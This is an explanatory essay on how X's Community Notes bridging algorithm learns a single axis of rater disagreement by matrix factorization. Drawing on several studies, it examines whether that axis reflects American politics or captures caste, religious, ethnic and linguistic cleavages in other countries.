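# Using bridging algorithms built for American politics in countries divided by caste, religion, ethnicity or language

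## Bridging, social cleavages and what is carried from one country to another

A bridging algorithm ranks or selects content by how much approval it gets from people who usually disagree with each other, rather than by total approval. The best-known example is Community Notes, which X (formerly Twitter) uses to attach short corrections and explanations to misleading posts. Volunteer contributors write the notes and rate each other's notes as helpful or not, and the algorithm picks which notes everybody sees. Twitter built and tested the system in the United States, where much political disagreement falls along a single left-right line. It now operates in countries where people also divide by caste, religion, ethnicity or language, and at least one other large company has built on its code. How well it can work in those countries depends partly on what is carried over with the software.

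Bridging can rank notes differently from ordinary voting. Suppose 60 of 100 raters belong to one political camp and 40 to another. All 60 people in the larger camp and 8 in the smaller approve of one note, so its total approval is 68 percent. A second note wins approval from 36 people in the larger camp and 24 in the smaller, for a total of 60 percent. A majority vote ranks the first note higher. A simple bridging rule might score each note by its approval in whichever camp likes it less, which would put the second note ahead, with 60 percent to the first note's 20. Requiring a larger majority would not ensure support from both camps. If one camp supplied 90 of the 100 raters, its votes alone could meet an 84 percent requirement.

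Twitter used an 84 percent requirement early in the project. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), the paper in which Twitter's own staff described the bridging algorithm, reports a December 2021 survey of Twitter users that compared the algorithm with this older rule. People who saw a note chosen by the older rule were 22 percent less likely to agree with the misleading tweet than people who saw no note. People who saw a note chosen by the bridging algorithm were 41 percent less likely to agree. Democrats found the bridging notes about 3 percentage points more helpful than the baseline notes, and Republicans about 10 points more. The 41 percent figure probably overstates the algorithm's effect, since the team used the same survey to choose among candidate methods. In a later survey, with new notes and a lower threshold for including them, the reduction was about 26 percent.

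Community Notes is one type of bridging system. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, use "bridging" for anything that increases mutual understanding and trust across divides, including discussions led by a human facilitator. They contrast it with the usual ranking on social media, which shows people what similar users liked, regardless of how dissimilar users reacted. One of their examples is Polis, an open-source tool for public consultations that has informed digital policy in Taiwan. Participants vote on each other's comments, and the software groups those who vote similarly and shows how much support each comment has in each group.

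All such systems need some way to tell who usually disagrees with whom. Community Notes takes this from past ratings, and a toy example from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, explains the principle. Alex and Harshita rate five notes about football videos as helpful, and Maria rates all five as unhelpful. When all three later approve of a sixth note, Maria's vote makes their agreement informative. Nothing in the example says why Maria disagreed the first five times. She may support another club, or belong to another religion, or just be hard to please. (The full algorithm makes a separate allowance for strict and lenient raters.)

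### Cleavages

In political science, a cleavage is a lasting social division along which people form groups and come into conflict. *The Measurement of Cross-cutting Cleavages and Other Multidimensional Cleavage Structures* (Selway, 2011) uses a broad definition that includes race, caste, ethnicity, language, ideology, class and religion.

In their classic account, *Cleavage Structures, Party Systems, and Voter Alignments*, Lipset and Rokkan (1967) traced the party systems of Western Europe to four conflicts. The building of nation-states set the central culture against ethnic, linguistic or religious minorities in the provinces, and the state against the church. Industrialisation set landowners against industrialists, and workers against employers. Every country had some version of several of these conflicts, but only a few conflicts ever polarise a given country's politics, and their order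 of importance differs between countries and changes over time. Conflict between town and countryside, for instance, produced lasting farmers' parties in the Nordic countries but rarely shaped party competition in France, Italy or Spain.

The same social division can matter politically in one country and not in another. The border between Zambia and Malawi runs through the lands of two peoples, the Chewas and the Tumbukas, and Posner (2004), in *The Political Salience of Cultural Difference*, treated it as a natural experiment. The two peoples differ culturally in the same ways on both sides of the border, but they are political adversaries in Malawi and allies in Zambia. Posner attributes this to the size of the groups relative to each country. In Malawi, each group is large enough for a politician to build a following on it. In Zambia, both are small, and a politician gains little by setting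 one against the other.

This evidence comes from one border and one pair of peoples, so group size may not explain every case. It is still strong evidence against the idea that cultural difference produces conflict by itself. It also means that a census table cannot show a country's main line of disagreement. This favours bridging software that works from people's behaviour, since a list of ethnic groups drawn up at a company's headquarters would include Chewas and Tumbukas for both countries and would be misleading for one of them.

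Countries also differ in whether their cleavages reinforce each other or cut across each other. Selway illustrates this with two imaginary societies, Saturn and Jupiter. Each has two ethnic groups of equal size, Blue and Green, and two religions of equal size, Alpha and Beta. On Saturn every Blue is an Alpha and every Green is a Beta, so the cleavages reinforce each other. On Jupiter the Blues and the Greens are each half Alpha and half Beta, so the cleavages cut across each other. Selway measures how much cleavages cut across each other on a scale from 0 to 1, calculated as one minus Cramér's V, a standard measure of association between two categories. Saturn scores 0 because a person's religion can be predicted perfectly from their ethnicity, while Jupiter scores 1 because knowing someone's ethnicity doesn't help predict their religion.

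In a companion article, *Cross-Cuttingness, Cleavage Structures and Civil War Onset* (2010), Selway found that the overlap of ethnicity and religion, combined with the number and size of a country's ethnic groups, helps predict whether a civil war begins. Earlier studies had counted groups on one cleavage at a time, and their results were inconclusive.

Saturn is the easy case for a bridging algorithm. Any note that wins approval from both Alphas and Betas has also won approval from both Blues and Greens, so it doesn't matter which of the two cleavages the algorithm has picked up. On Jupiter it matters a lot, because the Alphas and Betas who approve a note could all be Blues. An algorithm that bridges the religious divide could not detect that no Greens had approved the note.

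### From an American pilot to worldwide use

Twitter opened the pilot, under the name Birdwatch, on January 25, 2021. Contributors had to be based in the United States and have a phone number from an American carrier. Wojcik and colleagues report that after 45 weeks, 2,558 people had written 15,368 notes. They developed the algorithm on 7,088 notes and 3,261 raters, after excluding notes and raters with too few ratings.

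Candid.Technology dates the worldwide launch of Community Notes to December 2022, while *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) gives 2023. The dates probably differ because X opened the system in stages and at first let only people in certain countries contribute. According to the same paper, about 1.15 million contributors had given 135 million ratings to 1.9 million notes by March 2025.

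India joined Community Notes late for a country of its size. ETV Bharat reported that the first Indian contributors joined in early April 2024, shortly before voting in the national election began on April 19. Storyboard18 reported that X announced at the time that it had contributors in 69 countries and would keep checking that people "from different points of view" found the notes helpful, but X did not say which points of view it meant for India.

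X publishes its algorithm and the data behind it, so other companies can build on them. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace fact-checking by outside organisations in the United States with community notes. Meta says it initially built the system on X's open code. In late 2025 the system still covered only American users and content, in six languages, though Meta was planning to take it abroad.

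TikTok and YouTube have also tried bridging. TikTok began showing its version, Footnotes, in July 2025, with about 80,000 qualified contributors, according to TikTok figures cited in a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025). YouTube started a smaller experiment with viewers' notes in 2024. Both trials were in the United States, and there is no clear sign that either company has since launched its system in another country. Outsiders would have trouble studying TikTok's version anyway, because TikTok does not release the kind of contributor data that X does. Almost all the evidence so far on how bridging performs outside the United States is about X.

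### Three ways in which a system can be American

People who worry about exporting Community Notes often say it has American politics built in. The claim can mean at least three things, which have different remedies.

The algorithm places every rater and every note on a single axis of disagreement. Wojcik and colleagues chose one axis for practical reasons. Their data set was small, with a few thousand American raters, and a second axis would have reduced the average prediction error only from 0.076 to 0.073 while making the results harder to interpret and reproduce. They expected to add more axes as the number of contributors grew. Such a small improvement is to be expected in a country where most other disagreements follow party loyalty, so it does not show whether one axis is enough elsewhere.

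It is also easy to find real societies that fit badly on a line. Lipset and Rokkan describe the Netherlands as divided for close to a century into three separate subcultures, one secular, one orthodox Protestant and one Roman Catholic. If three camps are equally far from one another, any line has to misplace at least one of them, for example by putting it in the middle as if it were moderate. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, raises the same difficulty for present-day conflicts. In *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, it warns that a single measurement of polarisation can miss how politics, ethnicity, religion, language and caste intersect, and adds that Meta had given it no reason to think Meta's own version would be different.

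X has since added a file to its published code, *sourcecode/scoring/mf_group_scorer.py*, that provides for fourteen additional models that score notes for particular groups of raters. *Community Notes by X*, an explainer on a discussion forum, interprets their purpose as geographic and linguistic variety. If that is right, raters in Brazil and Ohio need not be placed on the same one-dimensional scale, though it would remain unclear whether a single scale is enough for Brazil.

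Any bridging system also needs cut-off points. In the American version that Wojcik and colleagues describe, the algorithm displayed a note if its note intercept, the part of its predicted rating that the axis and the raters' leniency do not explain, reached 0.40. It scored only notes with at least 5 ratings and counted only raters who had made at least 10. It also dropped raters whose early ratings matched the provisional verdict less than 66 percent of the time.

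The right value for each of these numbers depends on the raters. A threshold of 0.40 was sensible given how American contributors rated American notes in the pilot, but it could be too high or too low where raters are few or disagree in a different pattern. Meta told the Oversight Board that countries with less disagreement, or a different kind of disagreement, might end up with fewer published notes, and gave the example of countries where people divide more along "socio-ethnic" lines than by political ideology. The settings are at least easy to change. X has adjusted its own many times, and a company with enough local ratings could test other values before a launch.

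A bridging system can have American political categories built into it, such as the two parties or the American left and right. Wojcik and colleagues mention an earlier project, a "bi-partisanship leaderboard", that identified Democrats and Republicans on Twitter by how they described themselves and ranked users whose tweets both groups liked. This would not work in Malawi, where users do not describe themselves as Democrats or Republicans. Some evaluations of AI models also rely on American categories, grading a model's answers by where they fall between American liberals and conservatives.

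Community Notes starts with no information about what raters believe and estimates each person's position on a single axis from the ratings alone. The ends of that axis have no labels until a researcher compares the positions with outside data, such as which politicians people follow. If Indian contributors split mainly by religion when they rate notes, a model fitted to their ratings should produce a religious axis, or a party axis if they split mainly by party. When the software is used in other countries, it keeps the single axis and the American settings, but it has no built-in labels for left and right.

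Twitter did use American political categories when it checked whether the algorithm worked. Its surveys asked respondents for their party, and the main sign of broad appeal was that both Democrats and Republicans found the notes helpful. An equivalent check in India would have to ask about caste, religion and language as well as party. The algorithm's results also depend on whose ratings it learns from. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that more notes relate to the United States than to any other country, followed by Japan, the United Kingdom, Brazil and France. Wherever X pools ratings from many countries in one model, American disputes can shape the axis through volume alone, even if the model uses no party labels.

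## How the algorithm learns an axis of disagreement

Community Notes uses matrix factorization, a method best known from recommender systems. The data form a table with one row per rater and one column per note, and almost every cell is empty. Wojcik and colleagues report that in the American pilot, the average note had 10 ratings and the average rater had given 21. The algorithm searches for two numbers per rater and two per note that together reproduce the filled cells as closely as possible. Community Notes uses these numbers to give each note a single score that applies to everyone, whereas a recommender system would use them to show different things to different people.

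### Predicting a rating

X first turns each rating into a number: 1 for "Helpful", 0.5 for "Somewhat Helpful" and 0 for "Not Helpful". (The model in the pilot paper had only 1 and 0.) The algorithm then predicts every rating with the same sum:

predicted rating = global mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The global mean is a baseline for how readily raters in general approve of notes, and the rater intercept is one person's leniency or strictness. The two factors are the rater's and the note's positions on the axis. Their product raises the predicted rating when they have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs. The note intercept is the approval that the other terms don't explain.

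In an invented example with two notes, the global mean and the raters' leniency add up to 0.2. Note A has an intercept of 0.45 and a factor of 0.1. Note B has an intercept of 0.20 and a factor of 0.5. For a rater at +0.8 on the axis, the formula predicts 0.73 for note A and 0.80 for note B. For a rater at −0.8, it predicts 0.57 for note A and 0 for note B. If nine out of ten raters are at +0.8, note B has the slightly higher average rating, 0.72 to 0.71. But the algorithm scores notes by their intercepts, and note A's is much higher.

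### Why one-sided approval scores low

The algorithm adjusts all these numbers together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual ratings. But if ten like-minded people all approve of a note, a close fit can't show whether the note is good or suits their side, because a high intercept and a high factor would fit their ratings equally well.

Regularisation, a penalty on large numbers, decides between explanations that fit the ratings equally well. The penalty is proportional to the square of each number, and in the pilot the multiplier was 0.15 for intercepts and 0.03 for factors. An intercept of 0.4 therefore added a penalty of 0.024, while a factor of 0.4 added 0.0048. Because the penalty on factors is five times smaller, the algorithm explains as much as it can with the axis before it raises a note's intercept.

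The table below shows the effect in a simplified case. It applies the pilot's penalties once per rating, keeps the baseline at 0.2, and fixes each rater at either +0.8 or −0.8. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from X's data.

| Who rates the note | Ratings | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|
| Ten raters at +0.8 | All approve | 0.18 |
| Five at +0.8, five at −0.8 | All approve | 0.70 |
| Nine at +0.8, one at −0.8 | All approve | 0.58 |
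| Nine at +0.8, one at −0.8 | The nine approve, the one does not | 0.25 |

Every rater approved the first two notes, but only the second has approval from both ends of the axis. In the third row, a single supporter from the far end is enough to raise the score well past 0.40, the level at which X displays a note. So the formula doesn't require a majority in each camp, and where one end of the axis has few raters, each of them can have a lot of influence. X has since changed some of its rules to require a minimum number of raters from each side.

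As one would expect from such a model, most notes in the pilot data were highly polarised, and the notes with the highest and lowest intercepts tended to have factors close to zero. Wojcik and colleagues chose the heavy penalty on intercepts because they thought it worse to display a bad note than to miss a good one. Someone with other priorities could choose differently. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that the strength of the penalties helps determine how much polarising content goes without a note, whether or not the notes are accurate.

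### From a score to a displayed note

Besides the 0.40 threshold for Helpful status, the pilot had a lower threshold of −0.08. Notes at or below it counted as not helpful, and notes between the two thresholds needed more ratings.

The algorithm ran twice. The first run gave notes provisional verdicts, and the algorithm then checked how well raters agreed with them. Raters who had also written notes had to meet further conditions, such as having at least five times as many provisionally helpful notes as unhelpful ones. These filters removed roughly half of the raters and half of the ratings before the second run. They were meant to keep very poor raters from influencing the scores, but careful raters who regularly disagree with the provisional verdicts for reasons unrelated to the axis also fail the agreement check.

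X has since expanded the algorithm considerably. In Community Notes' *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), a revision of X's own documentation, the main model still runs twice, with a filter between the runs. It also applies a stricter standard to notes that get a surprising number of "Incorrect" ratings from people who the model predicts are unlikely to choose that label. Another rule marks a note as not helpful if raters on both sides of the axis mostly reject it and at least three people on each side have rated it. The two sides are raters with positive factors and raters with negative factors, whatever those factors represent.

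X also holds every note back for at least 30 minutes to collect more ratings, and for up to 180 minutes if a separate statistical model predicts that the note will soon lose its status. That model can only delay a note. Matrix factorization always determines the final status, according to documentation Community Notes published in March 2025.

Despite the many additions, the original formula is still a good guide to what X displays, though it doesn't reproduce every decision. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti fitted it to the public ratings up to March 2025 and compared their note intercepts with the statuses X had assigned. The intercepts predicted Helpful status with an AUC of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect prediction. This means that if you picked one note with Helpful status and one without it at random, the first would have the higher intercept about 92 times in 100. For Not Helpful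 status, the AUC was 0.97.

In November 2025, after criticism that notes appear too slowly, X announced a pilot of a new way of combining note scores, according to a public comment to the Oversight Board. Community Notes has also announced a test of a "Gaussian Model" that could produce many more helpful notes, with the results visible only to a random group of users. The algorithm's basic structure seems to have survived. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, still describe an algorithm that separates ideology from note quality by matrix factorization. They object that once the model has accounted for ideology, it gives all raters equal influence on the estimate of quality. A small group whose objections lie off the axis therefore has influence roughly in proportion to its size.

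### No political labels

The formula does not include anyone's party, religion, caste or nationality. The direction of the axis is also arbitrary, because multiplying all the factors by minus one leaves every product of a rater factor and a note factor, and therefore every prediction, unchanged.

Meta defines disagreement in the same way. A note needs a high enough combined score for "helpfulness", which is based on the number of helpful ratings from people with enough of a rating history, and "consensus", which is based on whether those people disagreed about earlier notes. Meta says its algorithm also considers whether the raters are likely to have different viewpoints on similar topics, but it infers this from past ratings too.

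The division a model learns this way could be trivial. If a model learned only from notes about Lionel Messi and Cristiano Ronaldo, its axis would probably run from admirers of one footballer to admirers of the other. Because the model learns the axis from ratings, a company does not have to study every country first, but nobody chooses the axis for its importance.

### Why one cleavage wins

With only one factor per rater, the algorithm does best by using it for the division that accounts for the most variation in ratings. For a division between two groups, that amount is roughly

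q × p(1 − p) × d²

where q is the share of notes on which the two groups differ, p is the smaller group's share of raters, and d is the gap between the groups' average ratings on those notes. The p(1 − p) part is largest when the groups are equal in size. It shrinks as one of them gets smaller, because a few unusual ratings add little to the total variation. Squaring d rewards sharp disagreement, but since ratings run from 0 to 1, d can never be more than 1.

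The figures below are made up to illustrate the formula. They are not estimates for any country.

| Division | Share of notes (q) | Smaller group's share (p) | Rating gap (d) | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal parties | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.036 |
| A small minority and everyone else | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.0029 |
| Two large religious groups | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.7 | 0.041 |

The party division explains about twelve times as much variance as the minority division, even though the minority and the majority disagree more sharply than the parties do. If the gap between the minority and the majority were as wide as the scale allows, the variance explained by their division would rise only to 0.0045, an eighth of the party figure. With a gap of 0.8, the minority division would have to affect more than 60 percent of all notes to explain as much variance as the party division.

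The third row shows that a division between two large religious groups can outweigh the division between parties. The formula more or less rules out a small group's conflict with everybody else becoming the axis when the same ratings also reflect a larger dispute.

People choose what to rate, so members of the minority would probably make up a larger share of the raters on notes that concern them. If they made up 30 percent of the raters on those notes, the figure would rise to 0.0067, still less than a fifth of the party figure. If they rarely rated notes at all, it would fall below the one in the table.

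The choice between the two divisions is also less absolute than it looks in the table. If nearly all members of the minority support the same party, the party axis already separates them from most of their opponents. If they lean towards one party, the axis may tilt a little towards the minority division. The difficulty is greatest when the two divisions cut across each other, as when the minority is split evenly between the parties. Moving all members of the minority to one end of the axis would then improve the algorithm's predictions of their ratings on 5 percent of the notes, but it would get about half of their ratings wrong on the 40 percent that divide the parties. Its predictions are more accurate overall if it places them by party and treats their disagreement with the rest of the country as error.

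The variable d measures a gap in ratings, not the severity of the conflict behind it. A dispute over tax policy can produce the same gap as a campaign to drive people from their homes, and if the tax dispute appears in more notes, the axis is more likely to reflect it.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the most common subject determines the axis in practice. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti classified posts that had received notes and found that 65 percent were political, while sports, the next largest subject, accounted for 6 percent. Political posts attracted 77 percent of the ratings. The researchers conclude that a rater's position probably reflects politics rather than, say, a favourite soccer team. A note about a match could then win approval from left and right even if everyone who approved it supported the same club.

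This might help explain why 18.5 percent of the non-political posts had a note with Helpful status, compared with 11.9 percent of the political ones. But people may agree more about non-political subjects, or users may be more likely to delete their political posts once a note appears under them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti couldn't separate these explanations because they had no access to deleted posts.

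### Models for particular topics

X has run into the same limitation, and in March 2024 it introduced topic models, which each learn a separate axis from notes on one subject. Community Notes' *Guide update for Topic Models* (2024) reports that the general models work well across a wide range of notes, but that narrower models represent viewpoints better on some topics. This implies that a person's place on the general axis doesn't always predict where they stand on a particular dispute.

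X defines each topic by a short list of seed terms, and its documentation gives "Messi" and "Ronaldo" as examples. If any note on a post contains a seed term, X assigns the post and all its notes to that topic. A classifier trained on those posts assigns other posts to the topic if they use related vocabulary. Posts that match more than one topic, or none, stay unassigned unless the classifier can assign them with confidence. In February 2025 X made it harder for the classifier to remove a post that contains a seed term, so that more notes remain under their topic's model.

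A topic model can stop a note from being displayed, but in the 2024 design it could not cause one to be displayed. It blocks Helpful status if the note's intercept on the topic's axis is below 0.25, or if the note's factor is above 0.5 in either direction, a sign that the note appeals too much to one side. It can do this only if there are at least five raters on each side of the topic's axis. Since March 2025 X has given notes more time to collect ratings when the topic model doesn't yet have enough.

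Topic models are the most promising part of the existing system for countries with several cleavages, because they allow a second line of disagreement to overrule the first. But someone at X has to decide which subjects get a model and choose seed terms for each in the right languages. Each model also has only one axis, which again captures whatever division explains the most variance within the topic. A model covering a religious conflict could still end up with a party axis if party supporters dominated the ratings.

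### Which countries share a model

X also divides ratings by geography. Its documentation distinguishes Core areas, such as the United States, where Community Notes is well established, from Expansion areas, where it has recently launched. The Core model uses ratings from people in Core areas, on notes that received most of their ratings from Core areas. Contributors in a newly added country therefore can't shift the Core axis, even if thousands of them rate American notes. The Expansion and ExpansionPlus models extend the system beyond the Core areas.

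In a shared model, the large number of American ratings does not necessarily have much direct effect on other countries' axes. If Japanese contributors rated only Japanese notes and nobody else rated those notes, no prediction the algorithm had to get right would multiply a Japanese rater's factor by an American note's factor. The algorithm would in effect fit a separate axis for each country, and the number of American raters would not affect the Japanese axis. This is why a single model fitted to 133 million ratings from all over the world, like the one Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used to test the axis in thirteen countries, can reflect local politics.

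American ratings matter when people rate notes across borders. Suppose an Indian contributor has rated 70 notes about American politics and 30 about religion in India. A single factor has to describe all 100 ratings, so it will mostly reflect the American ones. This is a small problem if opinions about American politics correlate with opinions about religion in India. Otherwise, the contributor's position on the factor is a poor guide to their side in the Indian dispute, and a note that appears to have approval from both sides of that dispute may not have it. The same thing happens on a larger scale when many people in a country follow American news or rate notes in English.

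Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the word "Hamas" was unusually rare in notes with Helpful status in the United States, the United Kingdom, Spain, Brazil and France. Contributors in all five countries evidently argue about the same war. It is harder to say how many of them rate each other's notes, because the researchers' method of assigning notes to countries assumes that people mostly rate content from their own country. They acknowledge that the method misses some cross-border activity.

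Countries in a shared model also share a global mean, even if their raters never rate the same notes. If contributors in one country rate more generously than the worldwide average, the algorithm has to attribute the extra approval to something. Because it penalises both rater intercepts and note intercepts, it will probably attribute some of that approval to the notes. More of that country's notes would then pass the 0.40 threshold because of rating style, while fewer would pass in a country with strict raters.

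The fourteen group models avoid some of these problems because people outside a group don't influence its model's axis. In its published code, X numbers the groups without naming a country or language, and reserves one for trials. X has contributors in 69 countries, so most countries can't have a model of their own.

A group model can score a note only if the note's author belongs to the group and at least 80 percent of its ratings come from the group. A note on a local matter will usually qualify. But if an event attracts worldwide attention and a quarter of the ratings come from abroad, the group model can't score the note, and the note's status depends on the pooled models. Riots and wars, where a wrong note could do the most damage, are likely to attract that kind of attention.

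According to X's documentation, the models use the same logic and parameters but different sets of ratings. So even a group model has a single axis and, by default, the pilot's threshold of 0.40.

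## What the learned axis measures in thirteen countries

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (*Science Advances*, 2026) made the widest comparison so far between the learned axis and an outside measure of politics. They fitted one worldwide model to the ratings that X had released by March 2025.

### Placing accounts by whom they follow

The researchers measure an account's politics by which members of parliament it follows. People mostly follow politicians they agree with, so two politicians who share many followers are probably close politically. The researchers collected the followers of members of parliament in 23 countries and kept accounts that followed at least three members and had at least 25 followers. They then used correspondence analysis to place politicians and followers in a common space, with followers close to the politicians they follow. The direction in this space that best explains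 who follows whom is the country's main political dimension.

That direction has no label either, so the researchers interpreted it using the Global Party Survey, in which experts score parties from left to right and by how strongly they criticise elites and institutions. They matched the average position of each party's members to the party's scores, which gave every account a left-right position and an anti-elite position. As a check, they used a language model to find users who described themselves as left or right in their profiles.

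The self-descriptions matched the left-right positions except in Poland, where they were reversed. The survey's left-right scale is mostly about economics, and Poland's Law and Justice party is right-wing but supports several left-leaning economic policies. The reversal doesn't affect the main results, which depend only on how well a scale separates the two ends of the axis. But it shows that researchers need to be careful when applying even "left" and "right" across countries.

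X doesn't reveal which accounts belong to its contributors, so the researchers couldn't compare raters' factors directly with the raters' own politics. Instead, they compared each note's factor with the politics of the person who wrote the post. Left-leaning raters tend to approve of notes on posts by right-leaning accounts, and right-leaning raters tend to approve of notes on posts by left-leaning ones. If the axis is political, the sign of a note's factor should therefore depend on the poster's politics. This holds in the United States, where 95.0 percent of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had negative factors and 94.6 percent of notes on posts by Democratic members had positive ones.

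This comparison works only for posts that still exist and for authors who follow politicians. Thirteen of the 23 countries had at least a thousand suitable authors, ranging from 1,275 in Mexico to 14,582 in the United States.

### How closely the axis follows national politics

Across the thirteen countries, an author's position on the main political dimension predicted the sign of the note factor with a mean AUC of 0.808, where 0.5 is chance. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report the highest AUC for Poland (0.850) and the lowest for Israel (0.729), but their supplement lists a higher value for Argentina (0.863).

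| Country | Main political dimension | Left-right scale | Anti-elite scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 0.863 | 0.682 | 0.860 |
| Poland | 0.850 | 0.838 | 0.846 |
| Spain | 0.842 | 0.850 | 0.787 |
| Germany | 0.840 | 0.817 | 0.772 |
| Canada | 0.836 | 0.839 | 0.832 |
| Brazil | 0.831 | 0.726 | 0.552 |
| Australia | 0.825 | 0.809 | 0.806 |
| United States | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.822 |
| Mexico | 0.818 | 0.758 | 0.814 |
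| United Kingdom | 0.780 | 0.793 | 0.735 |
| France | 0.775 | 0.787 | 0.589 |
| Japan | 0.731 | 0.760 | 0.715 |
| Israel | 0.729 | 0.624 | 0.719 |

The American figure is a useful benchmark because the axis there is almost certainly partisan. Seven of the other twelve countries have a higher figure. Some of the gap from a perfect 1.0 must come from the method, since the politicians someone follows are only a rough guide to their opinions. Notes on the same account's posts also don't all fall on the same side of the axis. For accounts with at least ten notes, 83.6 percent of an account's notes have the same sign.

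All three American figures are identical, presumably because there are only two parties. Any scale that scores parties then has the same two end points, so the comparison can't separate left-right politics from attitudes to elites, as it can in other countries. The anti-elite scale predicts the sign far better than the left-right scale in Argentina, and better in Israel and Mexico. The left-right scale is much better in France.

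Bouchaud and Ramaciotti single out Japan and Brazil as countries where the axis also tracks attitudes to elites. The evidence is stronger for Brazil, where adding the anti-elite scale to the left-right scale raises the AUC from 0.726 to 0.767, although the anti-elite scale alone is hardly better than chance. In Japan, adding it makes no real difference (0.757 against 0.760). Brazil's main political dimension also does better than the two scales combined, so raters there seem to divide over something that neither scale fully describes.

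The researchers also looked at who writes notes, information the algorithm doesn't use. In the United Kingdom, Spain, France, Brazil, Canada, Argentina, Poland and Mexico, contributors at opposite ends of the axis wrote notes on posts by clearly different sets of accounts. The contrast was weaker in Japan, Germany, Israel and Australia, so Japan and Israel score low on both tests. The researchers suggest that people in these countries may divide differently when writing notes than when rating them, or that ratings may not follow the same division as people's choice of politicians.

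Earlier work on Japan makes the second explanation plausible. *Political Polarization in Social Media* (2017) looked for clusters in political Twitter without fixing the categories in advance, and found six communities, at least one of them hard to place between left and right. The study covers opinion leaders rather than ordinary users, and it predates Community Notes. If the pattern has lasted, the algorithm has to place six communities on a single axis. Even so, Indicator's *Community Notes big in Japan* (2025) reports that Community Notes has been relatively successful there, in a period when the number of notes worldwide fell by 26 percent.

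### Whether the axis is American

In all thirteen countries, the learned axis is close to the main divide between the country's own parties, even though the model received no information about those parties. This is evidence against the simple claim that Community Notes imposes an American axis on the rest of the world. An axis that captured only American disputes would poorly predict whether a Spanish account follows Spanish socialists or Spanish conservatives.

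Notes on right-wing accounts have negative factors in all thirteen countries. The direction of an axis is arbitrary, so if the model had fitted a separate axis for each country, the chance of all thirteen having the same sign would be about 1 in 4,000. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute the agreement to people who rate notes from more than one country. Of those who had rated a Japanese note, 59.6 percent had also rated an American one, while only 7.3 percent of those who had rated an American note had also rated a Japanese one.

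So the national axes are connected, largely through American notes. Rating a single American note was enough to put someone in the 59.6 percent, so the figure doesn't measure how strong the connection is. The thirteen countries also aren't a good test of what cross-border rating does where the main local divide is unrelated to the American one. The connection should be weaker in X's live system, which has separate models for particular groups of raters, than in the researchers' single worldwide model.

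### A second axis in the ratings

The closest thing to a replication uses newer data and asks a different question. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, fitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings from 1.07 million raters and tested whether one axis is enough. They hid 2 percent of the ratings, fitted models with different numbers of axes to the rest, and measured how well each model predicted the hidden ratings. (They ran this test on a smaller, later release of X's data, because X had replaced the earlier one.)

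With no axis, the typical error was 0.377 on the scale from 0 to 1. One axis reduced it to 0.309. A second reduced it to 0.290, an improvement about a quarter as large as the first, and a third lowered it by less than 0.001. When the researchers shuffled the ratings at random, a second axis brought no improvement, so the gain does not come merely from giving the model more numbers to adjust.

They then checked whether the second axis reflects a viewpoint or just the subject of a note. They removed all notes they had classified as about COVID or Ukraine, estimated raters' positions from the remaining notes, and used those positions to predict ratings of the removed notes. The second axis improved the predictions more than the first did, by 0.064 versus 0.049 for COVID notes and 0.070 versus 0.031 for Ukraine notes. Raters evidently have some second disagreement that persists across subjects.

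Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the first axis as left-right politics and the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. That would fit the anti-elite results in the thirteen countries, since a model with only one axis has to combine both disagreements. But they based these labels on where subjects fall on each axis, not on a direct measure of what raters believe. Part of the second axis may also be regional or linguistic. X's modelling groups, which it assigns by region, country or language, explain 7.1 percent of the variance in active raters' positions on the second axis and 3.9 percent on the first.

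Notes that divide raters along the second axis are much less likely to be published. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right, X published 71.5 percent of those nearest the middle of the second axis and 11.7 percent of those furthest from it. Adding a second axis to the model would not by itself get the notes furthest from the middle published, because their intercepts were low in the two-axis model too. With one axis, such a note looks like a mediocre one that few people like much. The second axis would show that people at one end of it support the note, but X would still have to decide whether that support should count in the note's favour.

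The tiny gain from a third axis is also weak evidence about divisions within a single country. Suppose a religious conflict divides raters in a country with 2 percent of the world's ratings, and an axis for that conflict would remove a fifth of the squared error there. The typical error across all ratings would fall by only about 0.2 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for the third axis that Andreou and Sirivianos tried. A division that matters a great deal in one country can therefore barely change a worldwide average, so finding it would require a separate test for each country.

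The axis can also change over time. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) compares the periods before and after Twitter introduced bridging in March 2022. Contributors and notes were less divided on the axis afterwards, while raters' leniency and the quality of notes stayed about the same. Because the paper compares only two periods, new contributors might account for some of the drop in division. Whatever the cause, an axis that matched party politics in March 2025 may not match it later.

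### Divisions that parties do not carry

The thirteen-country study measures politics through parties at every stage. It positions accounts according to which politicians they follow, and uses a survey of parties to interpret those positions. This is a sensible way to study party conflict, but it can't detect a caste or religious division that isn't reflected in differences between the parties.

An imaginary country has two large parties. Each draws half of its politicians and half of its supporters from the upper castes and half from the lower castes. People follow politicians of their own party, so the main political dimension is party. If they also rated notes by party, the AUC might be 0.85, and researchers couldn't tell from the result that caste exists. If they rated notes by caste instead, the AUC would be close to 0.5. The researchers would then know that the learned axis wasn't the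 party divide, but not what it was.

If each caste had its own party, the AUC would be high whether people rated by caste or by party. The two cleavages would reinforce each other, as in Selway's Saturn example, so which one people rated by would matter less for bridging.

The choice of countries is also a limitation. India isn't among the 23 countries for which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti estimated political positions, even though it has more notes than several of the thirteen. They estimated positions for South Africa, Nigeria, Belgium and Switzerland, where race, ethnicity, religion or language has long shaped politics, but these countries aren't among the thirteen because too few authors there had received notes. Canada, Spain and Israel are included and add some variety in language, region and religion, and all three have parties based on these divisions.

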